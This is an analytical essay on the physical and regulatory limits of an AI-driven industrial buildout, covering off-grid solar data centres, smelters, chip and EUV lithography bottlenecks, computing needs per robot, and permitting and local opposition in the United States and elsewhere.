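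Handmer argues that large data centres should run entirely off-grid on solar panels and batteries. He thinks storing power for later can replace much of the need to move it from place to place. For each megawatt of computing, his design has 24 MWh of batteries, enough to run for a full day. In Texas, panels produce about a quarter of their full-sun output on average, so 4 MW of panels would cover average demand. He multiplies this by 2.5, to 10 MW, to keep the computers running 99.99% of the time, even in winter. Those panels take up about 10 acres, so a 5 GW data centre would need 50,000 acres (200 square kilometres).

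Such a site would need no grid transformers, because panels, batteries and chips all work with direct current. Its only outside connection could be an optical fibre. It could still need environmental approval, which Handmer considers the main obstacle to solar power in the United States.

Handmer predicted that most data centres breaking ground in 2027 would run mainly on solar power. That date now looks too early. Gas capacity in American grid-connection queues has grown by 66% since the end of 2024, while solar capacity has fallen. These figures leave out sites with no grid connection, but the rush for gas turbines also suggests that most buyers still prefer gas.

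Independence from the grid also takes more energy. Binder's design has about twelve hours of storage and no spare panels for winter. With Handmer's margins (2.5 times the panels and wiring, and twice the batteries), the on-site energy payback time would rise from 4.3 days to nearly 10, about the same as for power sent 1,000 km without those margins. This comparison slightly undervalues Handmer's design, because an automated economy could use the surplus summer power for work that can wait, such as making fuel.

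With present technology, the batteries would be the hardest part to supply. Storing a day's output from a second electricity supply as large as the world's present 3,500 GW would take 84 billion kWh of cells, or 42 years of present production. If cell output doubled every year, factories could make that many in about five years, while the panels alone would take four. Building all of the new supply without a grid could therefore add about a year to the first doubling of electricity supply, unless cheaper batteries such as Binder's iron-air design were ready.

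### Smelters, winter and remote ore

Data centres are unusually easy to run this way. Handmer notes that they can cut their power use substantially with little loss of computing, so a few cloudy days do little harm. Aluminium smelters are harder to run this way because if the power fails for more than a few hours, the molten metal starts to freeze in the cells, and restarting them can take months.

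Handmer points out that smelters have often had their own power stations, but those usually ran on coal or hydropower, which are available at night. A solar-powered smelter would need large reserves, and these would make up a larger share of its cost than of a data centre's. By the interview's figures, chips for a 5 GW data centre cost about $250 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. Handmer's 10 MW of panels for each megawatt of demand would add about $10 million at a dollar per watt installed. A smelter costs far less per megawatt than a data centre's chips, so its panels could cost more than the smelter.

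Batteries can't cheaply cover winter shortfalls, because storing a month's power in summer for use in winter would take thirty times as many batteries as storing a day's. Handmer's figures are for Texas. When Patel raised the problem of European winters, Handmer suggested building in Spain.

A few fuel-burning generators would help much more than extra batteries. Patel cites an estimate by energy writer Austin Vernon that a site could use 60% fewer panels if such generators supplied about 10% of its power in winter. That would cut Handmer's figure of 10 acres per megawatt to four. Factories could also slow down in the dark months. A factory running at half speed for three months would lose an eighth of its yearly output, which a fast-growing economy could tolerate if the work could be interrupted safely.

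Mines can't move to sunny regions, but they can ship some ores there for processing. At the freight energy Binder uses, shipping enough rich iron ore for a tonne of iron 4,000 km by sea takes about 0.7 gigajoules (GJ), compared with 13 GJ to make a tonne of steel. Copper ore contains too little metal to ship that far. Moving the 200 tonnes of rock that contain a tonne of copper the same distance would take 88 GJ, more than twice the energy now used to produce the metal. Miners therefore have to crush and concentrate copper ore near the pit, so a mine in a dark or cloudy region needs either a power line or its own fuel.

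Short private networks could serve most other industry. In Binder's design, sending power 100 km adds only half a day to the payback time. A robot economy could group its solar farms, smelters and factories in one sunny region, where they could share reserves, and leave the public grid to existing towns and businesses. It would still need converters, switchgear and the right to run lines across the land between its sites.

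## Chip fabrication

Robots and the converters in a private power network need power chips, which switch large currents on and off thousands of times a second. A typical motor drive has six power transistors and a microcontroller, a simple computer that controls when each transistor switches. A humanoid with 40 motors would contain about 240 power transistors and 40 microcontrollers, so making 10 million humanoids a year would take 400 million microcontrollers. That is little more than 1% of the roughly 30 billion microcontrollers the world makes each year, mostly with old and widely available equipment. Some power chips contain gallium, which is under Chinese export controls, but most are plain silicon.

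The AI processors that robots rely on are much harder to make. A robot has to carry some computing power to keep its balance, because a signal to a distant data centre and back can take too long to prevent a fall. Slower work such as planning can run in a data centre, where a chip can serve one robot while another recharges.

### Computing power per robot

Nobody knows how much computing a robot with human skills would need. *The AI Industrial Explosion* relies on a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose central estimate for matching a human brain is 1 PFLOP/s, or a million billion arithmetic operations a second. A server with eight Nvidia H100s, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, delivers about 30 PFLOP/s and draws 12 kW. It could run about 30 such robots around the clock, at 0.4 kW each. Running 100 million robots would take 3.3 million servers, containing 27 million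 H100s and drawing 40 gigawatts (GW).

The world already has about that much computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The total had tripled in a year, so sales in 2025 were about 13 million. If it has tripled again in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely, the stock is now near 60 million and this year's sales are about 40 million. The chips sold this year could then run 150 million robots, while Denain and Rivière think humanoid production might reach 10 million a year by the end of 2030.

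Newer chips would also need less than 40 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates OpenAI's 1.9 GW of data centres with about 1.7 million H100s, and at that ratio 27 million would need 30 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives just over 10 GW for 15 million, which implies about 18 GW for 27 million.

Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and the answer changes completely from one end to the other.

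| Computing per robot (PFLOP/s) | H100s for 100 million robots | Compared with all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | Power with H100s (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 270,000 | 1% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 million | 13% | 4 |
| 1 | 27 million | 1.3× | 40 |
| 10 | 270 million | 13× | 400 |
| 100 | 2.7 billion | 130× | 4,000 |

The last row would take more electricity than the world now generates.

Even the estimate in the central row may be too low. The 30 PFLOP/s figure is a peak rate for eight-bit arithmetic, and it assumes that half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Without that assumption, the server's rate is about 16 PFLOP/s, and real programs often reach less than half of the peak. With both corrections, 100 million robots would need well over 100 million H100s, about twice the present stock.

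Binder treats Carlsmith's central figure as a loose upper bound, because software built for one task can often do it with less computing than a brain uses. Robots already walk and sort parcels using computers that draw little more than 100 watts. These robots show that simple skills need little computing, but they are weak evidence of how much is needed to repair an unfamiliar machine.

Besides robots, AI that replaces workers' thinking would need chips. An employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a chip that runs nonstop can replace several, and Binder puts the requirement at only 0.23 PFLOP/s per worker. Replacing the thinking of all the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take about 210 million H100s. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, it would pass that level in early 2028, but chip factories may not be able to keep up.

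### From bare ground to working chips

Builders of a chip factory, or fab, first put up the shell and the cleanroom. The cleanroom has a floor that keeps out vibration, and its air is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Crews then install hundreds of machines and connect them to ultra-pure water, gases and exhaust pipes. In the next stage, qualification, engineers run test wafers (silicon discs 30 cm across) until every machine gives consistent results.

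Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. He expects cleanrooms to be the tightest limit on fabs in 2026 and 2027, according to the financial site LongPort.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has built fabs in four countries, so its record shows how much location matters.

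| TSMC fab | Type of chip | Construction began | Volume production began | Time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing, China | 16 nm | July 2016 | Spring 2018 | 21 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (Fab 18, first phase) | 5 nm | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | 27 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 12–28 nm | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| Phoenix, United States (first fab) | 4 nm | April 2021 | Late 2024 | 43 |

The lengths in nanometres (nm) name generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips. Nanjing was an easier project than Phoenix because it copied a process that was several years old and already worked in Taiwan. But most of the difference in timing arose after the buildings were ready. Machines began to arrive in Phoenix about 20 months after construction started, compared with 14 in Nanjing, and production began almost two years after that, compared with seven months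 in Nanjing. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled installers in Arizona. Robots with an experienced installer's knowledge could save most of that time, so a fab that copies a proven process might open in well under two years anywhere.

A finished fab still takes months to make its first chips. A 3 nm wafer goes through thousands of steps, including about 70 rounds of lithography, in which a machine projects part of the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Binder uses a production time of 90 days for an advanced wafer and assumes AI could cut this to a third. In an ordinary fab, a wafer spends roughly a third of its production time being processed and the rest waiting for machines. Eliminating the wait would require spare machines, but a fab short of machines would keep wafers queued at each one so that none sits idle.

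Early wafers also contain many faulty chips. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips (the yield) is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. An H100 measures 8.1 square centimetres. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only 20% of such chips would work, but with 0.1, 44% would. Halving the defects more than doubles the output without adding a single machine. A microcontroller of 0.1 square centimetres would have a yield of 98% even at the higher defect rate. Designers put spare circuits in large chips to rescue some of the faulty ones, so real yields are better than the formula suggests, but large AI processors still suffer most when a fab is new.

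### Packaging, memory and lithography in 2026

An AI processor has to be within millimetres of its memory, or it sits idle until data arrives. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, mounts both on a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and the shortage eased within about a year. Packaging is simpler than making the chips, so it probably won't limit growth for long.

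The shortage then moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips and running thousands of vertical connections through the stack. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of being good, 89% of twelve-layer stacks work, but if each has a 95% chance, only 54% do. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

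Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large amounts. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the lithography machines inside them. In June Nvidia approved all three as suppliers of the latest generation, HBM4, but this helps only to the extent that they have spare wafers. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* puts SK Hynix's share of the supply for Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 60–70%.

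Dylan Patel expects the bottleneck to reach lithography machines by 2028 or 2029. The most advanced layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. He works out how many machines a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs as follows:

- The chips take about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory.
- Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
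- A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.

Three and a half machines can make a gigawatt of AI chips in a year. At Binder's figure of 0.4 kW per robot, that is enough for 2.5 million robots. In practice it would be enough for more, because Rubin chips do far more computing per watt than H100s. Making chips for 100 million robots would occupy at most 140 machines for a year. Dylan Patel estimated that the industry had 250 to 300 machines in March.

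He predicted that ASML would make 80 EUV machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. Within four months that looked too low. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 machines in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring the totals to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In October the company warned that even this would not meet demand in either year, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML is now looking for ways to expand further. Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) adds that customers are trying to secure machines as far ahead as 2030.

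ASML has missed such targets before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* describes an earlier plan to reach a capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. ASML is still well short of that, partly because chipmakers cut their orders during a slump in 2023 and 2024. The miss is therefore weak evidence about how fast ASML could grow if customers wanted every machine it could build.

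If ASML keeps to its July plan, the number of EUV machines in use will grow by about a quarter a year and double in about three years, compared with 1.2 years for Binder's economy. But at first, chip supply could far exceed what robots need. Dylan Patel expects about 700 machines by 2030, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if phones and computers got none. At Carlsmith's central figure, that would supply 500 million robots a year, fifty times Denain and Rivière's 10 million humanoids.

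If robot production then doubled every 1.2 years and EUV machines only every three, that surplus would last about eleven years. If other AI work used nine-tenths of the chips, the surplus would last under five. At 100 PFLOP/s per robot, there would be no surplus, since the whole 200 GW would run only 5 million new robots a year. Better chips would delay the shortage in each case. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

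### Why prices are a poor guide to this limit

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, all electronics make up 6.4% of output, and he finds that the cost of robots and computing slows growth only slightly. But he also thinks chips and other complex machinery could plausibly limit growth more than energy, once solar power could be copied in weeks. Cost figures can understate such a limit. A gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, by Dylan Patel's figures, while the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion. If the price of those machines rose tenfold, the data centre would cost about 22% more, and a model based on costs would show slightly slower growth. But if ASML had no more machines to sell, the higher price would only affect which chipmakers got the existing ones.

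In 2021, carmakers built millions fewer cars than planned because they lacked control chips that cost a few dollars each. Many companies made those chips, whereas a single company makes all or nearly all of the supply of some equipment and materials used in advanced chipmaking. Lasertec, a Japanese company, is the only one that sells machines that inspect EUV photomasks using EUV light, and the Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film inside advanced chip packages.

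Stockpiles can protect chipmakers that depend on a single source. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene shut the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon. The mines reopened within weeks, and stocks covered the gap. Companies can store quartz or film cheaply for years, but they do not stockpile EUV machines.

Binder's 2017 tables are also too old to show the problem, since EUV machines entered mass production only around 2020. He treats imports as domestic products, so a Dutch lithography machine counts as ordinary American machinery.

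EUV lithography machines are hard to copy. In each one, a laser hits a falling droplet of tin three times to make it give off EUV light. Mirrors made of many extremely thin layers focus the light, because a glass lens would absorb it. The stencil and the wafer then move in opposite directions at up to nine times the acceleration of gravity, and the pattern has to line up with the layer below to within about 3 nm. Dylan Patel says that each machine has about 18 mirrors, that the German company Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people making the mirrors, and that the machine's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and tests it again, which takes many months.

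Dylan Patel gives two reasons why ASML doesn't expand faster. Specialists take years to train, and suppliers that have lived through several slumps don't believe the orders will last, so each expands a little less than its customers ask. Money and buildings aren't limiting ASML. Its planned expansion of nearly 70% in two years needs no new cleanroom, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). AGI would soon remove both of the limits Patel describes. An AI that learned to polish mirrors could be copied to every workshop at once, and suppliers would have little doubt about demand in an economy full of robots. They would still need more polishing, coating and measuring machines, some of which also come from very few makers.

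In steady growth, a slow supply of EUV machines would probably do little harm. Suppose expanding the supply ties up resources for three years before the first extra chips appear. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, this delay has the same effect as making the machines six times as expensive. Their cost per gigawatt would rise from $1.2 billion to about $7 billion, which would add 12% to the cost of computing and hardly affect the economy's growth rate. As with mines, the delay would mainly do harm if demand suddenly doubled.

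### Getting more from existing chips and fabs

Robots could get computing most quickly from the chips that already run other AI programs. Binder uses a price of about $2.50 an hour for an H100, which puts the computing for one robot at 67 cents an hour, compared with $30 for a human worker. Robot owners could pay ten times the present price and still spend less than $7 an hour per robot, so at first they could outbid most other users. The chips they took would no longer be available for designing better robots or answering people's questions.

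AI could also use chip capacity that now goes to phones and personal computers. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor chips. If people stopped buying phones, AI could in principle get eight times as many of those chips. Dylan Patel thinks this kind of shift is nearly over, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. The two views are consistent if the newest chips are counted separately. SemiAnalysis projects that Nvidia will take about 70% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027. The remaining capacity is mostly in older types of chip, and memory and packaging would have to expand before AI could use it.

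Older chips may suit robots better than they suit large AI models. Dwarkesh Patel suggested on his podcast that chipmakers could return to 7 nm, which doesn't require EUV machines. He pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, does about a third as many operations a second as its newer B100 at the same precision. Dylan Patel replied that the gap is wider in practice, because large models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. On two Chinese models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, although both generations use the same manufacturing process.

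That example also shows that much of the improvement comes from design and networking rather than smaller transistors, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip. A program for controlling a robot might fit on one chip or a few, and so lose little time on communication. More efficient programs would therefore need fewer chips and make old fabs useful. They would also need less memory, currently the scarcest component.

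ASML can make about 130 of the older immersion lithography machines this year, twice its EUV capacity, and plans the same 30% increase for 2027. Without EUV, a fab has to split the finest layers into several exposures. This takes more machine time and creates more chances for defects, and the finished chips use more electricity for the same work. These drawbacks are easy to accept if the alternative is a robot left idle for lack of chips.

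### What AI could speed up and what needs trials

AI can do much of the work of chipmaking without handling wafers, such as designing processors, planning the flow of wafers through a fab and finding the cause of a fault in years of sensor records. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better chip technology could still raise computing power about a hundredfold within the present approach, equivalent to between six and seven doublings of chip production. It estimates that bringing a new technology into existing fabs and making a stock of chips would take many months, compared with years for building new fabs.

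Better design is the faster way to expand computing. A new manufacturing process still needs physical experiments. An engineer who changes one step and waits for finished chips learns the result after about 90 days, which allows four rounds a year. If AI cut the processing time to 30 days, the engineer could run twelve. A fab can try hundreds of variations in the same round and can test a few steps separately in days. But some defects appear only when all the layers are in place, and each correction can reveal a new problem, so full rounds have to run one after another. Each experiment also uses machine time that could have made chips for sale.

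ASML had extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography working in some form in the early 2010s, but took another five to seven years to make it accurate and reliable enough for mass production. AI could have shortened that period by choosing better experiments and running more of them at once, but it could not have predicted which part would fail after months of continuous use.

Much of the necessary knowledge is also private. Forethought notes that chip researchers often pass on their skills from master to apprentice, which leaves little for an AI to read. An AI working inside TSMC or ASML could learn from the company's records of every wafer or machine it has made. A rival without those records would have to repeat many of the experiments.

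ASML has never sold China an EUV machine, and China's 7 nm fabs depend on ASML's older models. Dylan Patel is confident that China will make its own versions of the older machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year. He also expects it to have working EUV machines by then, but not to make many of them. At Carlsmith's central estimate, even older chips equivalent to a few million H100s could run 10 million robots, so China's lack of EUV machines would probably hold back its AI research long before it held back its robots.

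## Permits, land rights and public consent

A mine, a chip factory and a private power line between two solar farms all need permission. Officials check the plans against environmental law, a local council decides whether industry may use the site, and landowners must agree to sell or lose a compulsory purchase case. Opponents can then sue, and robots that build faster do not shorten any of these steps.

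### How approval holds up a project

In the United States, a project that needs a federal permit, land or money usually falls under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. The agency has to study the environmental effects before it decides, though it may still approve a harmful project. Most projects get an exemption or a short review. The largest need an environmental impact statement, in which the agency compares the plan with alternatives and responds to public comments. The Council on Environmental Quality found that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, and the median time fell to a little over two years in 2024.

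A lawsuit can delay a project by years, even if it fails. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group, studied NEPA cases that reached appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the permit and the end of the case. Agencies won about 80% of the time, but lenders are wary of financing construction while a case is pending.

On private land, local councils usually matter more than federal agencies because they set the zoning rules that determine what owners may build. Acquiring land can also be difficult. A company can choose among many sites for a factory, but a long power line crosses hundreds of properties, and one owner who refuses can force a detour or a court case. In South Korea, SK Hynix announced a group of chip factories at Yongin in 2019 but started building the first only in 2025, after disputes over compensation for land and over water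 from a neighbouring city.

### Approval times in three economies

Few statistics compare countries directly, so the table mixes averages, legal limits and single cases. The mining average comes from the US Government Accountability Office and the chip factory figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Project | What the figure covers | United States | European Union | China |
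|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Government approval | 2 years (average on federal land, 2010–2014) | 27 months (legal limit for priority projects) | – |
| Long power line | Planning and approval | 15 years (SunZia) | 10 years (SuedLink) | 1–2 years (typical) |
| Chip factory | Breaking ground to production (average, 1990–2020) | 24 months | 23 months (includes the Middle East) | 23 months |

The American mining figure is low compared with lead times of 19 years or more because it counts only federal review of a finished plan, and only for mines that won approval. Individual reviews took from one month to eleven years. A RealClearMarkets opinion piece, *Why the AI Race Is Being Lost in the File Cabinet* (2026), gives an average of seven to ten years to permit and build a major interstate power line, so SunZia was slow even by American standards.

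Chip factories took about the same time everywhere once construction had begun, but the American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, complained in 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that approvals took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Wei said that because suitable local rules didn't exist, the company had to help write 18,000 of them, at a cost of $35 million.

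A few objectors can make a large difference to a data centre project. In February 2015, Apple announced data centres at Athenry in Ireland and Viborg in Denmark. A few objectors challenged the Irish project in court, and Apple abandoned it in 2018 without having built anything. The Danish data centre opened in 2020.

Comparable averages for Chinese mines and data centres are hard to find. In one fast case, Zijin Mining took over the half-built Qulong copper mine in Tibet in mid-2020 and started production about 18 months later.

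### Applying before the need arises

A permit delay does less harm than an equally long construction lag because planners can apply early, as with mines and power lines. But in a fast-growing economy, they have to seek permits for a future industry much larger than today's. The table shows how many times larger the economy will be when a permit arrives than when planners applied.

| Wait for a permit | Doubling every year | Doubling every 1.2 years | Doubling every 2 years |
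|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 2 years | 4× | 3.2× | 2× |
| 5 years | 32× | 18× | 6× |
| 10 years | 1,024× | 320× | 32× |

If permits take ten years and the economy doubles every year, developers have to apply today for about 1,000 times its present capacity. No planning office could assess the sites for that much construction one by one, and few voters would agree to it in advance.

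Applying early also means giving up more growth when the wait is long. Suppose that surveys, drawings and legal work use 1% of the resources that go into a plant. In an economy that doubles every year, resources committed ten years before the plant opens could instead have grown 1,024-fold by then, so that 1% could have become enough to build about ten plants.

Such costs would slow an economy's growth. Machines that can copy themselves at a rate of 0.8 a year would double about every ten months. If 1% of each plant's cost had to be spent ten years before the rest, growth would drop to about 0.44 a year and the doubling time would rise to 19 months. If that 1% were spent only two years before the rest, the doubling time would still be about 11 months. AI could make applications far cheaper. If they cost 0.01% of the plant's total, even a ten-year wait would lengthen the doubling time only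 to about a year.

A major American air pollution permit normally lapses if construction doesn't begin within 18 months, so developers can't collect these permits years ahead. A permit also covers a particular design, which might be out of date after three or four doublings.

Governments can avoid much of this by reviewing an area once instead of each plant separately. In 2024 the US Bureau of Land Management opened over 31 million acres of western land to applications for solar farms. At 40 watts per square metre, panels covering all of it would supply 5 terawatts, more than a quarter of the energy the world uses. The bureau expected developers to use only a small part of that land. Each solar farm would still need its own approval, but officials could rely on the area-wide review for much of the analysis.

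### Paperwork, seasons and refusals

AI can shorten some parts of the approval process much more than others, and drafting is the easiest to shorten. An impact statement runs to hundreds of pages, mostly about soils, traffic, noise and wildlife. AI could write one in hours and revise it whenever the design changed, and officials could use AI to check it just as quickly.

The published tests so far cover small pieces of this work. In 2024, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory created NEPAQuAD, a set of questions about real impact statements, and tested five language models on it. The models answered better when software first picked out the relevant passages than when they received the whole document. Those models are now far behind the best, so the test is a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The British government has tested a tool called Extract, which turns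 old planning maps and documents into usable data. Extract took three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. Neither test measured whether a project got its permit sooner.

Opponents can use AI too. A British service called Objector, launched in 2025, searches a planning application for grounds to refuse it and drafts the objection for £45. If AI makes a detailed objection nearly free, councils may receive thousands, and many laws require officials to consider each one.

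Other delays come from steps that take a fixed amount of time. Offshore wind developers in Britain and Germany usually survey seabirds for two years, to allow for differences between seasons and between years. Robots could count every bird, but the survey would still have to cover those two years. Public notice periods are also fixed, and not following them properly can invalidate an approval. Prince William County in Virginia approved a site for 37 data centres in December 2023, but a judge cancelled the approval in August 2025 because the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

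Suppose an approval takes three years, with 18 months for drafting and checking, a year for surveys and six months for notice and hearings. If AI removed all the drafting and checking, the approval would still take 18 months, so an economy doubling every year would have to apply for nearly three times its present capacity to keep up with its growth. Shortening the wait further would require changing the law, for example to accept one season of surveys or to let people comment while the surveys are under way.

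Some permit applications are refused, not just delayed. Better documents don't help when a town simply doesn't want a factory, but money often does. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) quotes the economist Jacob Hochard on the "effective social veto" that communities hold. Hochard expects developers to offer more roads, schools and hospital improvements. Developers can afford to do so. The average data centre that met local resistance in early 2026 was worth $1.9 billion, according to the same article, so giving $10,000 to each of 10,000 households would add about 5% to its cost.

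Payments work less well when people object on principle. At Oak Flat in Arizona, above the Resolution copper deposit, Apache groups have fought for years to protect a sacred site that money could not replace. Robot factories might provoke similar objections from people who expect the robots to take their jobs.

### American reform and local bans in 2026

The United States has just changed its federal rules. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176.

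Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026) reports that the act limits how long lawsuits can last and narrows environmental reviews. The act also expands federal power to approve some interstate transmission lines. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents now have 150 days to file a case instead of five years. That removes the threat of a very late lawsuit, but a case filed just before the deadline could still take a long time.

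The act also makes it harder for the government to revoke a permit, which may matter as much as faster approval. In August 2025, federal officials stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was about 80% complete, and a judge let it resume a month later. A stoppage at that stage is far more costly than a slow permit, because nearly all the equipment sits idle. Courts could already overturn an arbitrary revocation, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains, but only after somebody sued.

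Critics think the act sacrifices too much for speed. House Democratic leaders argued that it "guts" NEPA and weakens tribal sovereignty, though 46 Democrats voted for it (CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026)). In October, a coalition of 185 groups had attacked the plan as a gift to data centres (Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026)). The administration predicts that the law will bring $1.5 trillion of new energy investment, but this is a political claim, and the law is only days old.

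Courts and regulators had already loosened some rules before Trump signed the act. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court removed federal protection from many wetlands, and dozens of new data centres have since avoided a slow federal permit (Willson, 2026, *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*). In a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the court told judges to defer more to agencies and said that a review need not cover the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells a railway would serve. The day before the signing, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that sharply limits how far states can use water law against mines and pipelines (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

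Local politics is moving the other way. Most data centres stand on private land and need state and local approval, which the act leaves largely unchanged. Liu and colleagues report that voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centres in November, including at least 17 total bans. New governors in at least nine states campaigned on pauses or restrictions. In the first half of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centres worth about $198 billion. That count combines short delays with cancellations, so it overstates how much opponents have stopped permanently.

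These bans cover a small part of the country, which has over 3,000 counties. The federal government also owns more than a quarter of American land, and local zoning generally doesn't bind it there. Solar panels on about a sixth of that land could supply all the energy the world now uses. A determined president could therefore find sites despite local bans, though not always near water, ore or a port.

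Permitting reform itself took about four years. Senator Joe Manchin first demanded it in 2022, according to Heatmap's *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026). An economy doubling every 1.2 years would grow tenfold in that time.

### Would the buildout move elsewhere?

Binder doubts that rules could stop a buildout, because it would move elsewhere. If one American state banned robot factories, companies would build them in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States refused and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI, and countries would always be tempted to defect.

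Companies do move factories in response to local opposition. In 2008 Tata Motors abandoned a nearly finished car plant at Singur in West Bengal after long protests by farmers whose land the state had taken. The company chose a site in Gujarat within days and opened a new plant there in June 2010. The protests delayed Tata by about 20 months and permanently moved the factory out of West Bengal.

Data centres have moved across borders too. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, and capacity in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred by 2025. But Johor then began rejecting applications itself, partly over water and power. Data centres that moved there also still depended on American chips, and in 2025, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia started requiring permits to re-export them.

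That dependence weakens the argument for small countries. Suppose a permissive country has 0.1% of the world's industry and industry elsewhere doesn't grow. The country would need ten doublings to match the rest of the world, which would take about 15 years if the first took four years and each later one took 1.2. Foreign investment and imported machines would speed this up greatly, but other governments can block both. They could also refuse to sell the country lithography machines, magnets or robot parts, or shut out its exports.

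China, by contrast, has about 30% of world manufacturing. On the same assumptions, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in under five years. Binder's argument is therefore much stronger for large industrial powers than for smaller economies, although he says an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere". For the same reason, an agreement among a few large powers might hold for years, as long as they control the supply of advanced chips.

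The history of treaties gives some support to both sides. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them, even though they offer a large military advantage. But nuclear inspectors can focus on a few materials and plants, whereas a robot economy uses ordinary factories. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, and they would be harder to control once more countries could make them.

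Mines can only be built where there is ore. In 2023, mass protests and a Supreme Court ruling in Panama closed Cobre Panamá, a mine that produced about 1.5% of the world's copper and accounted for around 5% of the country's economy. It was still closed two years later, despite the large income Panamanians gave up. Other countries could make up the loss of one mine, but if several of the largest producing countries refused to expand, mining elsewhere could not replace the copper. Buyers would have to use less or pay whatever those countries asked.

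Panama gave up much less by closing the mine, though, than a country would by refusing an industry that could double its output every year or two. The closure also gave Panama's neighbours no military power. People might decide differently if refusal left them visibly poorer and weaker than a rival.

### States that can overrule objectors

Davidson and MacAskill discuss on Forethought's podcast why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial buildout. In its work on intelligence explosions, Forethought also argues that if AI progress came to depend on building chip factories, it would be more likely to heavily involve countries such as China and the Gulf states, which combine strong industry with permissive regulation.

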